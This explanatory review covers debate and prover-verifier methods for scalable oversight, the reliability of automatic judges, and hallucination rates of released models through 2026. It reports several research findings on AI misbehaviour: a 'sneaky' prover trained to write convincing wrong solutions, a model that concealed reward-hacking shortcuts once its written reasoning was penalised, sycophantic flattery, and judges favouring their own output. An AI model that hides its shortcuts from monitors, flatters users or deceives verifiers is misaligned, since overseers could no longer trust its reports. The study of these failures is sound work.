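In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less decides between them. Each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes, which could keep one-sided evidence from misleading the judge. Early results were poor. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that people did about equally well with and without the arguments.

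Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results on questions from QuALITY. Only the debaters could read the story, but a program checked whether their quotations came from it. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

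Part of this gain comes simply from receiving information about the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made a stricter comparison, testing debate against a single adviser who had read the story and might be arguing for the wrong answer. People filled every role. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single adviser.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of subjects, with models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but this comparison gave mixed results on mathematics, logic and other tasks where the debaters and judge had the same information. Debate therefore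 seems to work mainly by bringing relevant evidence to the judge, and it may add little when the difficulty is in the reasoning.

These experiments mostly used models that had not been trained to win debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train models to win them in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and the judge, also a model, became about four percentage points more accurate. Training a single adviser to be persuasive produced no such improvement. The gain is small, but it suggests that an opponent can keep models from becoming more persuasive at the expense of accuracy, at least when the judge can check quotations from a text.

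### Answers that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model in two roles, rewarding the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. Next, they trained the verifier on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and repeated the cycle.

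Over several rounds of training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training also produced more convincing errors. Rewarding only correctness had made solutions harder to follow, and OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking them.

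The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the training uses them to separate helpful solutions from sneaky ones. It is useful where answer keys exist for training but users will have to check answers themselves.

### How reliable automatic judges are

Most of the successful experiments in factual training used automatic judges, whose accuracy varies greatly with the task. The small fact-checking model in the FLAME experiments agreed only loosely with human annotators. Checkers with a search engine and a stronger language model do better. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) compared such a checker, called SAFE, with human verdicts on about 16,000 claims and found that the two agreed on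 72%. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the people right in 19.

If SAFE and the human annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would have been right about 93% of the time and the annotators about 77%. Both figures are upper limits, because SAFE and the annotators can make the same mistake. SAFE also had an advantage, since it could search the web while the annotators had worked from Wikipedia. So the result shows that automatic checkers can be more accurate than hurried annotators, but not that they match expert fact-checkers.

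Judges that compare whole answers have other weaknesses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Two weaker judges preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list in 91% of tests, compared with 9% for GPT-4. The team also saw signs that some models favour their own answers. These judges are several generations old, but close agreement with human preferences is still weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that matches those preferences also matches the ones that lead people to overlook factual errors.

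Narrower instructions and reference information seem to help evaluators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a grader that established whether the user's claim was valid before classifying the model's response to it. The grader matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples, and the labels experts agreed on for 93% of 99 others. These are good results for detecting when a response wrongly agrees with a user, but they don't measure how well the grader checks dates or drug doses.

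The judge's instructions can also introduce a bias. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges told to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony, which they chose as likely to reward sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with judges told to downplay those values. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The effect was modest even with values chosen to produce it, but developers can easily avoid it by testing the judge's instructions on examples in which the user is wrong.

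### A penalty that changed only what the model wrote

An evaluator can also think a model is taking fewer shortcuts when it is only mentioning fewer of them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied its shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

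Anyone judging this run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement. The case involves shortcuts rather than facts, but if an evaluator penalised a model for expressing uncertainty, the model might similarly learn to stop expressing it while guessing just as often.

### What evaluators need

Access to evidence has the strongest support as a way of helping evaluators recognise correct answers. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose by 23 points with the story and hardly at all without it, and debate helped most when it gave the judge evidence from a text.

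More time would plausibly help evaluators too, but the evidence is less direct because none of these experiments varied the time limit alone. QuALITY allows a rough comparison. Groups of three to five people with no time limit established its correct answers, while Wen and colleagues' raters, who had three minutes, got more than 40% of their judgments wrong even before the model had any RLHF. Time pressure probably explains many of those errors, but the model was also arguing for its answer.

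Expertise helps, though its effect is hard to separate from that of effort. Hosking and colleagues found far more errors than their crowdworkers did, but they also had more reason to look carefully. The students who judged programs knew Python well but still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

Asking about one kind of error at a time makes people pay more attention to errors. When Hosking and colleagues had raters check a list of possible faults before giving an overall score, the score reflected those faults more closely. But the raters' general impression of an answer still affected how they judged each fault. They marked an answer as less factual when it was shown with the wrong prompt, although its facts had not changed. Breaking a judgment into small parts is therefore useful mainly to people who can also check each part.

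Finally, the evaluator must remain reliable on the answers that training produces. Wen and colleagues also rewarded their models directly for correctness, using answer keys and the full set of programming tests. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Where no answer key exists, developers need to recheck the evaluator against careful human judgments as the model changes. Automatic detectors of deception may not be able to replace these checks. The team tested one that almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model.

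## Hallucination rates in released models

Developers usually change several things between one model and the next, which can include the pretraining data, model size, feedback training, reasoning time and access to search. A lower hallucination rate in the newer model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of feedback training. Released models are still worth examining because people use them and most of the feedback experiments involved much smaller models.

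### OpenAI's models in 2025

Hallucination rates in OpenAI's models rose before they fell. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* relays a New York Times report on o3, then the company's most powerful system. On PersonQA, an OpenAI test about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, more than twice as often as the earlier o1. The smaller o4-mini also did substantially worse than o1.

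One possible explanation for why o3 hallucinated more than o1 is the "hallucination tax", in which rewarding only correct solutions removes a model's habit of declining to answer. But o1 was also a reasoning model, so reasoning training alone can't explain the difference. The hallucination rate also doesn't show whether o3 knew less or attempted more questions. In September 2025, OpenAI attributed much of the hallucination problem to scoreboards that rank models by accuracy and so reward guessing.

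GPT-5 reversed the rise. OpenAI published charts of hallucination rates on three sets of prompts that call for long answers, once with web browsing and once without. These are the rates for biographies, the FActScore prompts:

| Model | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |

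On all three sets, with or without browsing, o3's hallucination rate was more than five times that of gpt-5-thinking. On biographies, browsing cut o3's rate by 18.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 20.5-point drop from replacing o3 with gpt-5-thinking and leaving browsing off. A company that released a new model and turned on search at the same time could therefore report a large improvement without changing how it used feedback.

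Search can't explain the whole fall, because the small GPT-5 model made fewer errors from memory than o4-mini made with web access. OpenAI also tested GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, and both had rates between 5.6% and 6.9% on biographies without browsing. The older GPT-4o therefore had a rate several times lower than o3's on this test, so part of GPT-5's improvement reversed an increase in errors in the previous generation. The charts don't give the number of correct claims per answer, and a model can lower its rate by writing less about people it has little information about.

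### Knowing more and guessing less

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, comes closer to separating what a model knows from whether it declines when it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and it reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and a net score. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so declining doesn't lower it, and a model that declines every question scores 0.

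When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and so scored lower than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, which was only slightly above 0. It led because it rarely guessed, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next mainly because of their accuracy.

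A year later, the best models score far higher. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Version 1.1 drops the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so these numbers probably understate the improvement since 2025.

The two models got there differently. If *A* is accuracy and *H* the hallucination rate, wrong answers make up *H*(1 − *A*) of all questions, and

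$$\text{net score}=A-H(1-A).$$

Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, so a net score of 54 implies an accuracy of about 59%. Fable's accuracy is 68%, so a net score of 46 implies wrong answers to 22% of the questions. The rest of the table follows, with rounding:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
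| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable answers more questions correctly than any other model on the list, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. Per hundred questions, Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than roughly half as much harm as a right one does good. Rewards for abstention are designed to produce this trade, but the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that feedback made Carbon more cautious.

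A model may also have a very low hallucination rate because it has little factual knowledge and declines to answer most questions. On an earlier version of its list, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would be a poor source of facts.

### Comparing figures from different reports

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a rate of 4.2% for Carbon, taken from the same benchmark in November 2026. This is much lower than the 11% Artificial Analysis gives for Carbon at high effort, but close to the 4% it gives for a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, also at high effort. Voss doesn't name an effort setting, so the 4.2% may belong to Carbon at another setting or to Argon. The rate covers only questions the model failed to answer correctly, not all questions. A rate of 4% means that out of 100 such questions, the model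 gave a wrong answer to four and declined or partly answered the rest.

In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) had listed much higher rates from the older version of the test: 28% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These rates and the 4% belong to different models, so the gap between them does not measure five months of progress. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek may not have changed at all.

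When a new version of the test drops a question that a model got right, the model's accuracy and net score fall, but its hallucination rate stays the same because correct answers don't enter into that rate. Still, comparisons are safest when they use one version and state the effort settings.

The blog post also says that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, but that follows only if the two models are equally accurate. If, hypothetically, GPT-5.5 got 60% of the questions right and GLM-5.2 got 25%, GPT-5.5 would be wrong on 34% of all questions and GLM-5.2 on 21%, a ratio of 1.6.

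Its main argument is that very large models trained on vast amounts of factual text learn to always have an answer, but its own list doesn't support this very well. It describes Fable 5 as one of the biggest models in the world, yet Fable 5's hallucination rate was little more than half of GPT-5.5's. Something other than size must account for much of the variation. Training on when to decline is a good candidate, though five models are too few to confirm this.

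In March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which is probably an error. Opus's net score at launch was only slightly above 0. A model that never answers wrongly has a net score equal to its accuracy, so a true rate of 0% would mean that Opus left almost every question without a full answer. The same page listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as the highest, at 56%. Fable 5.1's 68% on a harder set of questions suggests that the best models have also come to know more, and feedback training contributes little to that.

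### What OpenAI reported in 2026

More recently, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* announced "a significant step up on factuality" for a fast, cheap model meant for everyday work. Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) puts the error rate at 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the previous model in the line, and 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra, both measured on an internal OpenAI benchmark at low reasoning effort.

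That is an impressive fall of 69%, but it applies to a narrow comparison. An ordinary user of GPT-5.6 Terra would surely have noticed if more than half of its answers were wrong, so the benchmark must consist of unusually difficult material. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, has a section on performance in cases that users had flagged. If the benchmark draws on cases like those, it selects for the older model's failures. Some of the fall would then be regression to the mean, because a new model makes different mistakes that nobody has looked for yet.

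GPT-5.6 Terra has six reasoning settings, from "none" to "max", according to Oxen.ai's page *GPT 5.6 Terra*. The gap at "low" could shrink at a higher setting, where the older model has more opportunity to correct its own errors. If the benchmark doesn't count "I don't know" as an error, a model that declined to answer more often would also score better without giving more correct answers.

Model size is a less likely explanation here than in most comparisons between generations. OpenAI charges half as much for GPT-6.1 Terra as for its predecessor, and a much larger model would normally cost more to run. The remaining explanations are better data, better feedback and training on the output of a stronger model, and their effects can't be separated using the two error rates alone.

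The figures for the company's larger model, GPT-6 Astra, show how unstable such rates can be. OpenAI's launch post, published on September 3, 2026, initially listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) tracked changes to the rates through archived copies of the page. By 5:20 that afternoon they were 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing them afterwards. OpenAI told Fortune it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

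The correction improved the figures for both models, so it may well have been made in good faith. But within hours it raised the reported reduction in hallucination from 66% to 79%, though neither model had changed. If two research papers differed by that much, the difference would look like a real effect.

Astra's improvement is also the hardest to trace to a cause, because the scale of training and the kind of evaluator changed at the same time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors. It was also the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training.

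### Errors that persist and errors that have nearly gone

Tests of short factual questions cover only some of the ways an answer can be wrong. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, used questions closer to those people ask. Staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some questions were simple, and some concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

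Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, which is consistent with the gains preference training has produced on common misconceptions. However, chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when its four nations have different ones. Answers to the same question sometimes changed over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

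Feedback is unlikely to catch some of these errors. If a model states England's rule as if it applied everywhere, a rater in England will see a correct answer. If a policy changes after training, an answer that the evaluator rightly approved becomes false, and only a search or a warning about the date can then help the reader. With 22 questions, the report is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are.

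Also, strong 2026 models still had high hallucination rates on HalluHard, a multi-turn conversation test. Single-question benchmarks can't detect when a model makes a false claim early in a conversation and then builds on it.

Other well-known failures have almost disappeared. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend for each finding and called it expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. They found that 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

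The clearest drop in hallucination is in invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely made up a reference, though some other models still do. Models also hallucinate less about specialist subjects and invent fewer names for software packages, but they still do both.

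Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception have expired, including the finding that models give up a correct answer when the user objects. But a narrower form of sycophancy has grown, in which models match their praise to the user's stated preference. This pattern would make sense if developers had trained hard against failures they could check against an answer key. There is no answer key for whether a poem deserves praise, and an evaluator may well prefer the flattering reply.

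Language models used as judges have also become more biased toward their own output. This should worry developers who use models to supervise training, because a judge that favours answers like its own may pass its mistakes on to the model being trained.

### How much credit feedback deserves

Developers' public statements reveal only a little about their training methods. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, says that expressing uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. OpenAI presumably trains its models to follow this rule, but the rule doesn't show how heavily guessing is penalised, who or what checks the answers, or whether the company teaches the behaviour by imitation or by reward.

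Of OpenAI's two small reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini and almost as many right ones. Feedback that penalises guessing should produce this pattern, whereas pretraining on more data should raise the number of right answers.

The newer model was also good at choosing which questions to decline. If o4-mini had declined the same number at random, it would have been right on about 12% of all questions and wrong on 36%, compared with the newer model's 22% and 26%. TruthRL's reward for declining changed Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, keeping right answers almost constant while cutting wrong answers by more than half. The TruthRL experiment changed little besides the reward, so feedback is a likely cause of OpenAI's result. Supervised training on examples of declining could also have contributed, as could reasoning that helps the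 model detect its uncertainty before answering.

The case that feedback training improved accuracy is weaker for GPT-5's drop in false claims on biographies, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many true claims were lost along with the false ones. It is weaker still for Astra, because its scale also changed so much, and for the rise in the best AA-Omniscience accuracy, which looks like knowledge from pretraining. Invented references may have nearly disappeared because of feedback, since a program can check whether a paper exists, which makes a reliable reward easy to provide. But the cause could also be that larger models have memorised more real papers.

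A developer could settle much of the question of how feedback training affects hallucination by publishing one table of the same model's right answers, wrong answers and refusals immediately before and after that training, with search turned off. OpenAI published part of such a comparison in 2023, when it reported GPT-4's TruthfulQA and exam results before and after RLHF.
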